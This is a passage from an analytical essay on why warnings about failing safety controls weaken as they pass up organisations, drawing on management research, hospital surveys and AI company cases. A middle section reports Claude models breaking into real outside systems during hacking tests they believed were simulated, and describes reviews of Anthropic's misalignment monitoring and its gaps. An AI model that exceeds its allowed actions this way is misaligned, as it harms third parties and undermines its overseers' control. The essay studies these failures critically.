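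Leading for Change's *Spotting the Iceberg of Ignorance* connects the figures with Yoshida's work for Calsonic, a Japanese maker of car parts. Its author admits not knowing whether they are accurate, but finds them representative. Advisorpedia's *Why Leaders Miss What Employees Know* presents them as research findings from a Japanese car manufacturer that apply to organisations in general. None of these retellings reports how many people Yoshida asked, what counted as a problem or how anyone established that a manager did not know of it, so readers have a name, a year and a company but no data to check.

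The numbers themselves are odd. A survey of employees couldn't show that they know about 100% of the problems, because it would miss any fault that nobody had noticed, such as the switched-off classifiers at Anthropic. So the 100% must be true by definition, with "problems" meaning those that some employee reported. The figures also imply that middle managers know about only an eighth as many problems as supervisors, a far steeper drop than at any other level, and the retellings don't explain it.

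Even if the 4% figure were accurate, it would be of little use for judging safety. A chief executive doesn't need to hear about a broken chair or a late delivery, and in a well-run company supervisors fix most problems themselves. The useful figure would be the share of serious faults in safety controls that reach someone with the power to stop the work, which the 4% claim does not measure.

### Why firms stop people going over a manager's head

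An engineer could bypass all three managers by writing to the chief executive. Many firms have rules or customs against this. The obvious reason is to save the chief executive's time, but Friebel and Raith (2004) offer another in *Abuse of Authority and Hierarchical Communication*. Managers who fear being replaced by their subordinates may deliberately hire weak ones, and a firm can remove that fear by stopping subordinates from talking to top management.

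The model has a boss, a manager and a worker. The manager may be good or bad at the job, and the boss can't directly see which. The manager chooses how hard to look for a good worker, and then the manager and worker carry out a project. If the worker is good and the manager is bad, the worker can prove this to the boss, but the proof gets through only with probability φ, which measures how open the channel from worker to boss is. If the proof arrives, the boss promotes the worker. Otherwise, the boss keeps the manager if the project succeeded and hires a new one if it failed.

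Some invented numbers show the bad manager's problem. Suppose the project succeeds 40% of the time with a good worker and 20% of the time with a bad one. The manager's chance of keeping the job is then

- with a good worker: (1 − φ) × 40%
- with a bad worker: 20%

The manager does better with a good worker when the channel is closed (φ = 0), but is safer with a bad one when more than half of the worker's messages get through. A completely open channel may therefore carry no messages, because bad managers have made sure that their workers have nothing they could prove.

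Friebel and Raith show that a firm's best policy on communication between subordinates and their manager's boss can be anywhere from a total ban to complete openness. A ban is more profitable than complete openness if the boss has no control over whom the manager hires, gains nothing else from open communication and values later output no more than present output. Relaxing any of these conditions can make openness the better choice. The firm could also compensate managers who lose their jobs to a subordinate. Full compensation removes their fear of being replaced and makes open communication best, although it may cost more than it is worth.

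A ban on subordinates going directly to the boss keeps some bad managers in their jobs and deprives the boss of other information. The model represents the value of avoiding these losses with a single number, and the higher it is, the more open the channel should be. That number should include the value of warnings about safety controls. A firm that seldom has accidents can easily set it too low, and the model, like Levitt and Snyder's, leaves out harm to outsiders.

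A firm might try to get both advantages by letting staff bypass a manager to report safety problems but not to question the manager's competence. In practice the two are hard to separate. A report that a monitor has been off for a month also implies that somebody failed to check it, and the manager will read it that way.

The evidence that firms restrict communication for this reason is indirect. Friebel and Raith quote management writers who warn that bypassed managers become suspicious or resentful, and cite a survey of 305 firms in which only 9% had subordinates appraise their managers. Firms might avoid such appraisals for other reasons, such as doubts about their accuracy. Researchers could test the theory by checking, for example, whether restrictions are tighter where promotion brings a large pay rise and where firms fill senior posts from within, as it predicts.

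Some employees go over their boss's head. *Why Employees Break the Chain of Command*, published in strategy+business, describes a questionnaire completed by about 150 employees in health care, banking and other industries. It suggests that leaders find out why employees do this, because the reasons can point to deeper problems in the organisation.

### From the chief executive to the board

The board of directors is one step further from the work than the chief executive, and may hear about the company mainly from that person. If the chief executive in the example also passes on 80% of warnings, a board that hears nothing should put the chance of a fault at 3.7%. If the chief executive passes on none, the board should keep its estimate at 5%, because it would hear nothing whether or not the control worked.

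Former directors of OpenAI say they had trouble at this step. On 17 November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It gave no examples. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, and within five days the company had agreed to take Altman back. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board, including Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley.

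Toner said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so the directors had practically no way to know how well those processes worked. She also said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 from Twitter.

Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025) describes a more specific case, in which Altman told the board that a joint safety panel of OpenAI and Microsoft had approved three additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that the panel had approved only one. If this account is right, the false assurance left the directors worse off than silence would have, because it gave them a reason to stop asking whether the panel had done its work. Toner found the discrepancy by checking the record behind the summary, the kind of second source that Downs recommended.

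Two members of the new board, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, rejected the former directors' claims in *The Economist* that same month. They cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. The firm concluded that the old board had acted because its relationship with Altman had broken down, not out of concern about the safety of products or the pace of development. Taylor and Summers also said they had found Altman forthcoming in their own dealings with him.

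The review and Toner's account could both be right. Directors can lose trust in a chief executive over inaccurate reports about safety processes without believing that any particular product is dangerous. OpenAI published only a summary of the review. The summary explains why the old board acted but does not cover what Altman had told the board about each process.

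## Do leaders think their controls are better than they are?

If warnings weaken as they pass up an organisation, senior managers should rate its safety more highly than the staff who work with its controls do. Researchers can measure this difference, called the perception gap, by asking both groups the same questions. Some of the largest surveys of this kind took place in hospitals.

### Hospital managers and front-line staff

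In 2001 Sara Singer and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 6,312 people at 15 California hospitals, including senior executives, physicians and a random tenth of the other staff. About 47% replied. In *The Culture of Safety* (2003), they counted "problematic" responses, which suggest a weak safety culture, such as disagreeing that senior managers supported patient safety. On average 18% of responses were problematic and another 18% were neutral. Front-line workers gave more problematic responses than senior managers, and nurses gave more than staff who did not treat patients.

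In a larger survey in 2004 and 2005, Singer and colleagues collected answers from 18,361 people at 92 American hospitals. Front-line workers gave problematic responses 1.4 times as often as senior managers, a difference of 4.8 percentage points, which implies rates of roughly 17% and 12%. Supervisors fell in between, about three points above senior managers. The gap between front-line workers and senior managers was wider among nurses and narrower among physicians.

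This difference is modest, far smaller than the one in the "iceberg of ignorance". But the questions were about the general safety climate, and a senior manager can agree that safety needs work without knowing that an alarm on one ward is switched off. Occupations can also differ by more than ranks do. When David Gaba, Singer and colleagues put similar questions to American naval aviators, only 5.6% of the responses were problematic, against 17.5% for hospital staff.

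Staff who fear blame may also be reluctant to criticise their managers on a questionnaire. *Survey on patient safety climate in public hospitals in China*, which used the same scoring method at six hospitals, found that only about 5% of responses on senior leadership were problematic, compared with 79% on fear of blame. If staff did hold back, the true gap is wider than the surveys show.

Survey scores from small groups of managers are noisy. *Patient safety culture among the nursing staff and quality assurance managers* surveyed staff at public hospitals in Gauteng, South Africa. Only nine of its 436 respondents were quality assurance managers, so if one of them changed an answer, the managers' score on that question would move by 11 percentage points.

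### Refineries and computer security

An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in March 2005. An independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, then surveyed the workforce at BP's five American refineries. The panel reported in 2007 that managers generally viewed process safety (the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic leaks) more favourably than operators and maintenance workers did.

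The panel also found that BP had wrongly taken its improving record on personal injuries as a sign that its process safety was sound. Executives could make this mistake without anyone softening a report, because the injury figures were real but measured a different danger. Slips and falls happen often enough for a company to count them, whereas a refinery with faulty alarms can run for years without exploding.

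Surveys about computer security are less consistent. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook* (2022), 92% of business executives agreed that their organisation had built resilience to cyberattacks into its risk management, but only 55% of security leaders did. But in a survey the same year by Proofpoint, a company that sells security products, 65% of board members thought their organisation was at risk of a serious cyberattack within a year, compared with 48% of chief information security officers.

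Proofpoint benefits when directors are worried, so its figures deserve some caution. Still, the two surveys are compatible, because directors can fear an attack more than their security chief does and also wrongly believe that the company has prepared for one. The World Economic Forum's question is more relevant here because it concerns whether a safeguard exists.

### Whose rating is closer to the truth?

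A gap between leaders' and staff's ratings shows that at least one group is wrong, or that the groups have different things in mind, but not which group is closer to the truth. Nurses know their own ward but may generalise from one bad month. Executives see figures for the whole hospital but are also rating their own work. The same doubt applies to NASA's conflicting estimates of the risk of losing a space shuttle, and to the disconnect an expert panel found between managers and staff at Boeing.

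*Relationship of Safety Climate and Safety Performance in Hospitals* (Singer et al., 2009) compared 91 hospitals' scores from the 2004 survey with indicators of potentially avoidable harm in Medicare records from 2005, adjusting for how ill the patients were. Patients suffered less of this harm in hospitals where front-line staff rated safety more highly, but senior managers' ratings did not predict how much occurred.

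This is some of the best evidence that the people nearest the work know more, but it has two weaknesses. A hospital has few senior managers, so their average score is noisy, and noise alone can hide a real relationship between their ratings and harm. The study also tests whether ratings rank hospitals correctly, not whether they are too high or too low overall. Front-line staff could be too pessimistic at every hospital and still predict harm better than their managers.

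Honest staff ratings can still mislead executives at AI companies. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) describes informal polls in which Anthropic employees with access to the company's most capable internal model said, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. Outside researchers estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Both figures could be accurate, since a person can write code 12 times faster and still wait a week for a training run. But an executive who treated the poll as a measure of the company's progress would greatly overestimate how much faster it was improving its models.

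### METR's check on a claim of low risk

Those outside researchers work at METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR runs on donations and takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it free use of their models. In 2026 METR reviewed parts of two of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company assesses whether its models could cause a catastrophe.

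The first review, in May, examined Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but thought Anthropic had not shown it. Anthropic's evidence included a survey of how staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, but agreed because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

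The next review covered misalignment, the danger that a model will pursue aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that the company's models were unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that severe and pervasive misalignment was unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that monitoring and other controls would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model did misbehave.

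Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

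Two people can agree that a risk is low but disagree about the controls, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a catastrophe can happen only if a model is able to cause one, has a motive to, and gets past the controls.

| | Able | Has a motive, if able | Gets past the controls | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company, weak model | 1% | 10% | 20% | 0.02% |
| Reviewer, weak model | 1% | 30% | 70% | 0.21% |
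| Company, strong model | 50% | 10% | 20% | 1% |
| Reviewer, strong model | 50% | 30% | 70% | 10.5% |

When a model is weak, leaders and reviewers can agree that the risk is low even if they disagree about the controls, so they don't have to find out who is right. The disagreement becomes urgent only when models improve. By then, a leader who remembers that the reviewers agreed the risk was low may be relying on safeguards the reviewers never endorsed.

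Anthropic had left some examples out of the public version of its report. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. That doesn't necessarily mean Anthropic's leaders rated the monitoring higher than their engineers did. Somebody at the company knew of these examples and put them in the internal report, but the review can't show whether executives read them and drew the same conclusion.

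Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on the internal report and described the exercise as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

By late October Anthropic was telling investors about some of the same weaknesses. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*, the company stated in its filing to go public that its monitoring did not cover every deployment and might miss subtle misbehaviour. Companies list risks in such filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the statement doesn't show how seriously anyone took them. But it makes it hard to argue that Anthropic's leaders didn't know about the gaps in coverage.

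### A factor of two

METR's November work concerned a smaller difference in wording. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

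The public sentence was true of the central estimate, but a reader could take "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean 1.3 or 1.9, and would not learn that the company was unsure whether it had reached 2. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

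A separate METR assessment, based on 11 weeks of access to internal data and about 15 interviews, estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The October estimate doesn't by itself prove that the August report was wrong, because the pace may have risen in between. The private version of the August report, which Anthropic wrote at the time, is better evidence.

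In that version, doubt about the figure reached the people who prepared the report, but little of it appeared in the published text. This resembles the softened drafts that are a sign of filtering inside a company, except that here the final version went to the public. It is weak evidence that Anthropic's leaders had deceived themselves.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its policy on scaling up models safely, replied in a post on the day METR published. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces the post, in which McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended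 them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

This trade-off leaves outsiders relying on METR's word instead of Anthropic's. METR's reviewers have less reason than Anthropic to be optimistic, but they disagreed among themselves, and their estimate depends on the method. Brinsa reports that other assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks give results from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

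Anthropic soon moved closer to METR's position. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought the company appeared to have already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

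### Tests that were not isolated

Anthropic's leaders seem to have been wrong about one control. Between January and July 2026, Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests that the company believed had no connection to the internet. An outside partner had built these tests, and a configuration mistake had left them connected. The models had been told they were in a simulation.

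Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought a model might have had internet access, and disclosed three incidents on 30 July. That search had missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across them in August while gathering material to share with METR for an outside review, and found a fourth incident that had happened about seven months earlier, in January.

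Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but finding four known incidents is a weak test of a search. A search that missed 30% of such incidents would still have a 24% chance of catching all four (0.7⁴), assuming each was equally easy to find.

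Other developers found similar cases. CNN reported in August 2026 that Meta had confirmed one (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). The Indian Express reported in September that Google had confirmed one too (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*). OpenAI's retrospective review that month also found cases the company had not detected at the time.

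Anthropic's account of the discovery begins with a search of stored transcripts, not an employee's warning. If no engineer at the company or its partner had noticed the connection, there was no warning for a manager to soften or an executive to disbelieve, and the failure was one of detection. That conclusion would change if someone had sent an earlier email about seeing a test reach a real address, or if the partner had sent a query that nobody answered. For Meta and Google, confirmation that an incident happened doesn't show whether anyone inside knew. OpenAI's Hugging Face incident is different because some staff there had seen warning signs weeks before.

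The transcripts contained evidence that the systems were real, and Anthropic judged that its models had given that evidence too little weight and pursued their tasks recklessly. But people could act on the evidence only if a person or monitor had read the transcripts.

A survey would not have revealed this kind of failure. If someone had asked Anthropic's executives and engineers in the spring of 2026 whether the tests were isolated, both groups would probably have said yes, so the survey would have shown no perception gap even though both were wrong. A company that measures only the gap can therefore be reassured by agreement based on one partner's unchecked assurance.

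Anthropic also had to revise its explanation of the incidents. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relates a criticism from Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, that Anthropic told Congress the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later walked this back. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, conceded that the company could have handled the letter better. The first explanation blamed a setting that an engineer could correct, but the later assessment called the models' behaviour misaligned, which implied that correcting the setting was not enough.

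More than one of the company's controls failed in this period. Mowshowitz's summary of the August report, *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists other lapses that Anthropic disclosed, including one in which unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources without monitoring. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing them, but each lapse means that the controls were for a time weaker than anyone reading a description of them would have thought.

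Caroline Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic has temporarily stopped many evaluations that give models internet access, as well as adding real-time monitoring. In the research post describing these steps, Anthropic warned other developers that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it".

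## Do people in power give warnings too little weight?

Leaders can overrate their safety controls because warnings never reach them, or because they give too little weight to the warnings they receive. Opinion surveys can't separate these explanations, but an experimenter can by giving every participant the same advice and measuring how much each one's judgment changes.

Most participants have been students estimating things like tuition fees or the value of a jar of coins. The results are good evidence that people in general undervalue advice, and fair evidence that feeling powerful makes this somewhat worse. They are weaker evidence about how executives respond when they hear that a control is failing. Interviews with auditors and studies of working managers provide more direct evidence of that.

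### Weight of advice

In the standard experiment, a participant estimates a quantity, sees another person's estimate of it, and may then revise the first answer. The weight of advice is

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the participant ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the participant adopted it fully. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022) give the example of someone who first says 150, hears 163 and settles on 155, which is a weight of 5/13, or 0.38. A leader who puts the chance that a monitor will fail at 5%, hears 30% from an engineer and moves to 12% gives the engineer's advice a weight of 7/25, or 0.28.

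That leader would be fairly typical. In the early studies that Himmelstein and Budescu cite, average weights were commonly between 0.2 and 0.3. Across a wider range of experiments the average is nearer 0.4, and it gets close to 0.5 when participants believe the adviser is good.

To see why 0.3 is usually too low, suppose the right answer is 100. If one person says 80 and another says 130, they are off by 20 and 30, but their average, 105, is off by only 5. If both are too high, say 110 and 130, their average is off by 20, which is no worse than the average error from picking one at random. So someone who can't tell which person knows more should normally average the two answers.

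If one of them does know more, the best weight changes. When neither person is biased and their errors are independent, it is

V₁ / (V₁ + V₂)

where V₁ is the participant's own average squared error and V₂ is the adviser's. If an engineer's errors are typically half the size of the leader's, V₁ is four times V₂ and the engineer's advice deserves a weight of 0.8. A weight of 0.3 would be right only if the engineer's errors were about one and a half times as large as the leader's. According to *Context of advice*, many experiments provide expert advisers, and there even equal weighting is a form of discounting.

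Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people discounted advice relative to their own opinions. They attributed this to people knowing the reasons for their own opinions but not the adviser's reasons. They also found that people formed a view of an adviser quickly, and that a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain. This could hurt engineers who give honest warnings. An engineer who warns about 20% of sound controls, as in the earlier examples, has an 89% chance of raising at least one false alarm in the first ten. A leader who overreacts to that false alarm will give too little weight to the engineer's next warning.

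An average weight can also hide very different responses. Himmelstein and Budescu model declining advice, adopting it and compromising as separate responses. If half of leaders ignore a warning, 40% move halfway towards it and 10% adopt it fully, the average weight is 0.3. Someone who saw only the average might think every leader had moved a little, when half had not moved at all.

### Does feeling powerful make it worse?

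See, Morrison and colleagues (2011), in *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy*, tested this in four studies. Two were experiments, in which the researchers chose at random who would be made to feel powerful.

In one experiment, 254 adults from an online panel estimated the value of three jars of coins from photographs. Some then spent two minutes writing about a time when they had power, some about a time when they lacked it, and the rest about what they had eaten in the past three days. Next, they saw the estimates of a supposed peer, which were really the correct answers rounded to the nearest dollar. People who had written about having power gave this advice an average weight of 0.19, compared with 0.28 for those who had written about lacking power and 0.26 for those who had written about food. So recalling power made people less open to advice, while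 recalling powerlessness had no noticeable effect.

In the other experiment, 126 undergraduates estimated tuition fees at seven American universities. This time the advice came from real earlier participants and varied in quality. Students who had written about having power gave the advice an average weight of 0.19, compared with 0.25 for those who had written about lacking it.

In both experiments, participants who felt powerful were more confident in their first estimates but no more accurate. Confidence statistically explained part of the effect of power on advice taking. But See and colleagues measured confidence without manipulating it, so something else that accompanies confidence could be the cause. They found no sign that the cause was mood or a failure to see other people's point of view.

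The evidence that power makes final judgements worse is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After seeing the advice, students who felt powerful were off by $10,015 on average, and those who felt powerless by $8,748. A gap at least this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time if power made no difference. However, the students who felt powerless came significantly closer to the result they would have got by always averaging their own estimate with the adviser's.

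See and colleagues also surveyed 208 people who were about to start a business degree, most of whom still had full-time jobs. The participants rated their own power at work, and their colleagues rated how willing the participants were to reconsider decisions. People at the top of the power scale were estimated to score only about a quarter of a point lower than those at the bottom on the six-point scale for taking advice, after adjusting for other things, including whether colleagues thought the person was a good leader. Without these adjustments, the correlation was −0.09, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers left out ratings from subordinates and used only those from peers and team members, so the survey doesn't show how the participants treated warnings from subordinates.

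*Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking* (Tost, Gino and Larrick, 2012) found much larger effects with a similar writing task. In the first experiment, 107 students guessed people's weights from photographs and could earn $1 for each guess within 10 pounds. Students who had written about having power completely ignored the advice they were given on 66% of their guesses, compared with 34% for a control group and 26% for students who had written about someone having power over them.

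Participants who felt powerful also discounted advice from more skilled advisers. In a second experiment, with 132 students and jars of coins, some participants learned that their adviser had practised ten times with feedback. Students who felt powerless gave these advisers more weight than inexperienced ones, but students who felt powerful did not. Across both kinds of adviser, the average weight was 0.14 for students who felt powerful and 0.63 for those who felt powerless. In a third experiment, with 199 students, some heard that their adviser had been among the top 5% of performers. Students who felt powerful ignored this expert 56% of the time, compared with 7% for those who felt powerless.

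Tost and colleagues think powerful people treat an expert as a rival. In the third experiment, participants who felt powerful reported feeling more competitive than the others when the adviser was an expert, but not when the adviser was average. In a fourth, prompting powerful participants to feel cooperative towards their advisers led them to give an expert's advice more weight than a novice's. If this carries over to real organisations, a powerful leader will be most inclined to resist the engineer who knows the most about a control.

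The two papers' results differ in the size of the effect. Tost and colleagues' second experiment and See and colleagues' online experiment both used jars of coins, but the gap between participants who felt powerful and those who felt powerless was about 1.4 standard deviations in the first and 0.45 in the second. Participants who felt powerful gave advice a similar weight in both experiments (0.14 and 0.19), while those who felt powerless gave it a weight of 0.63 in one and 0.28 in the other. Tost and colleagues paid for accurate answers, which may explain some of the difference.

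There is also some doubt about the data. Behavioral Scientist's *Amid Uncertainty About Francesca Gino's Research* describes a project that some of Gino's co-authors started because of concerns about her joint work. Their website, Many Co-Authors, covers all her co-written articles and publishes what the co-authors say about where each study's data came from. Nobody has checked these answers, and a paper's inclusion is not evidence against it. Still, until an independent team repeats Tost and colleagues' experiments, See and colleagues' smaller effects are safer to rely on.

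The table shows why the size matters by applying the different weights to a leader who thinks a control has a 5% chance of failing and then hears an engineer estimate 30%.

| Source of the weight | Weight of advice | Leader's new estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Best weight if the engineer's errors are half the size of the leader's | 0.80 | 25% |
| Best weight if the two are equally accurate | 0.50 | 17.5% |
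| See and colleagues, online experiment: felt powerless | 0.28 | 12% |
| See and colleagues, online experiment: felt powerful | 0.19 | 10% |
| Tost and colleagues, second experiment: felt powerless | 0.63 | 21% |
| Tost and colleagues, second experiment: felt powerful | 0.14 | 8.5% |

By See and colleagues' figures, most of the shortfall is unrelated to power. People who feel powerless give advice a weight of only 12%, and feeling powerful lowers that by only two points. So a company that appointed humble leaders would still have leaders who gave warnings too little weight. By Tost and colleagues' figures, however, power would account for nearly all of the shortfall.

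Leaders who feel powerful may also receive fewer warnings. Tost, Gino and Larrick found in *When Power Makes Others Speechless* that leaders who felt powerful dominated the conversation, so their teams communicated less and performed worse. This happened only when the leader held a formal position, because the effect depended on team members giving way to the leader. The same doubt about the data applies to this study.

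### The deaf effect in experiments

In experiments on the deaf effect, each participant plays a manager who hears that a software project is in trouble and has to decide whether to continue it.

In 2006 Michael Cuellar, Mark Keil and Roy Johnson varied the credibility of the person bringing bad news. Sarens and Nuijten (2016), in *What happens when internal auditors experience that managers turn a deaf ear*, explain that one way to lower an auditor's credibility was to say the auditor tended to "cry wolf". Cuellar reports that participants thought the report more relevant when it came from a credible auditor, and that those who thought it relevant were more willing to abandon the failing course of action.

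*The Role of a Bad News Reporter in Information Technology Project Escalation* (Lee, Cuellar and colleagues, 2014) found that people were also more likely to ignore bad news if reporting it was not part of the messenger's job. The study varied the same two factors as the earlier experiment with 105 undergraduates, and Cuellar worked on both, so the results may not be independent.

The finding about credibility doesn't show that people give warnings too little weight. A manager should give less weight to a warning from somebody who often raises false alarms, and the participants adjusted in the right direction. We can't tell whether they adjusted too far without knowing how often the auditor had been wrong.

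The finding about the messenger's job is more worrying, because an engineer whose job doesn't include reporting problems has less reason to mention a doubtful one and may speak up only when the evidence is strong. In the earlier examples, a leader who starts at a 5% chance of a fault should move to 17% after a warning from someone who readily reports doubts, but to 61% after one from someone who waits for solid data. A leader who listens mainly to people with a formal duty to report would then give the stronger warning less weight.

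Lee and colleagues also found that men saw less risk than women did and were more likely to ignore warnings. See and colleagues found that women took more advice than men in their survey and in a study of 63 students, but gender made no significant difference in their two experiments.

*An Examination of the Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting* adds that people were more likely to disregard a warning if they overestimated their own control over events or thought their surroundings were highly political. One of its three experiments repeated the test in the United States, Germany and China. According to Sarens and Nuijten, the results only partly confirmed the expected effects of national culture.

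Nuijten, Keil and Commandeur (2016), in *Collaborative partner or opponent*, ran two experiments on how decision-makers see the person who warns them. People who saw the messenger as a partner thought the warning more relevant, perceived more risk and were less willing to continue the project than people who saw the messenger as an opponent. The difference was smaller when the choice was framed as one between losses instead of gains. It was larger when people felt they had a lot of control over the project, so a manager who feels in charge may be especially likely to dismiss a warning from a perceived opponent.

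A manager can learn little about whether a warning is true from how friendly its author is. If managers give the same report from the same kind of expert less weight when its author seems hostile than when the author seems friendly, they must be misjudging it in at least one of the two cases. But in practice, a manager may have grounds to suspect that an opponent is exaggerating, and would then be right to discount the warning somewhat.

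### Eleven warnings that managers did not heed

Sarens and Nuijten interviewed senior internal auditors in the Netherlands about 11 projects, mostly in financial services, on which a manager had not heeded their warning. Internal auditors check their own organisation's work and report on its risks. The auditors interviewed were all independent of the managers they warned, and reporting bad news was part of their job, so the experiments suggest these managers should have been fairly receptive.

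Some managers avoided the message. One stopped answering an auditor's phone calls, but picked up within seconds when a colleague called instead. Another came to a meeting without having read the auditor's note and asked why the auditor was bothering him with details. Others attacked the auditors' competence. One told the chief audit executive that auditors lacked the knowledge to judge such a complicated matter.

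Managers could also neutralise a warning politely. A risk director met an auditor in his office, listened kindly and said he was glad the work was being done, but the auditor came to feel that he was "just talking to a wall". In another case, the project's steering committee did not discuss an auditor's note because the note supposedly needed more recent data. The auditor had to repeat interviews while the project continued.

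Sarens and Nuijten sort these responses into not hearing, ignoring and overruling, but the overruling group combines different kinds of response. One executive in it disagreed with the auditors, which is closer to discounting their warning. The manager who asked for newer data may have doubted the findings, or may have believed them and wanted time. In two of the 11 cases, the project manager had a financial incentive to deliver on schedule, which is a reason to continue even when a warning seems true.

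The outcomes suggest that seniority alone does not make people discount warnings. The organisations eventually stopped, redirected or restructured eight of the 11 projects. In five cases, changes came only after the concerns had reached executives above the manager who had resisted them. These executives had more power than the manager but usually had less of their reputation at stake in the project. A wish to defend one's own project can explain this pattern, which is hard to explain as an effect of power.

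The study can't show how often managers are wrong to resist a warning, because the auditors chose the cases as examples of the deaf effect. Sarens and Nuijten acknowledge that this leaves out cases in which the auditor was badly informed, or in which the manager ignored the warning and the project succeeded. The managers also did not give their side, and some may have had good reasons that the auditors did not know or accept.

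### How managers treat people who speak up

Research on employee voice examines how managers judge people who raise problems. *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (Ethan Burris, 2012) found that managers rated employees who challenged the way things are done as worse performers than those who supported it, and were less likely to endorse their ideas. A warning about a safety control is nearly always a challenge of this kind, since it implies that something people set up has failed.

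People may dislike a messenger even if the news isn't a criticism. Leslie John, Hayley Blunden and Heidi Liu found in *Shooting the Messenger* (2019) that people disliked those who told them bad news, even when the messenger had done nothing to cause it. This gives employees a sound reason to keep bad news to themselves, which is known as the mum effect. But a leader may resent an engineer and still believe the warning and shut down the system.

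Managers with too little confidence may be as hard to warn as those with too much. Nathanael Fast, Burris and Caroline Bartel found in *Managing to Stay in the Dark* (2014) that managers who doubted their own ability to do the job were more averse to employees speaking up, and traced this to defensiveness. This need not contradict See and colleagues, who blame excessive confidence, because the two papers measure different kinds of confidence. A manager can be sure that a control works and still worry about being unfit to manage, and both could make a warning unwelcome.

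Other work suggests that managers are more open than their staff think. In 2019 the University of Notre Dame reported on a study by Charlice Hurst and colleagues of 214 employees and 55 of their leaders. Each leader was told that two employees had sent messages about a hypothetical decision, and divided 100 points between them to show how much each interested them. Leaders were no more receptive to concerns from employees they had a good relationship with, contrary to what the researchers had expected. They were more accepting of concerns from higher-ranking employees they did not feel close to. Most employees thought it important to put things positively to a manager, but only about a third of the managers said they preferred positive messages.

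This seems to conflict with Nuijten and colleagues' finding that people heed partners more than opponents, but the studies measured different things. Hurst and colleagues recorded which message leaders wanted to see, whereas Nuijten and colleagues recorded what people did after receiving a warning. People also don't necessarily see a colleague they don't feel close to as an opponent. The preference for higher rank is worrying for safety because the person who tests a control is often junior.

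Elad Sherf, Subra Tangirala and Vijaya Venkataramani blame organisations more than managers' egos. Maryland Smith's *Why Your Boss Can't Hear You* (2019) summarises their four studies: experiments with 160 students and 424 working adults, and two surveys of real pairs of employees and managers. Managers often failed to ask for employees' views because they focused on short-term disruption rather than later benefits, or because they had little control over their own work, which leaves a manager little to gain from hearing about problems they cannot fix.

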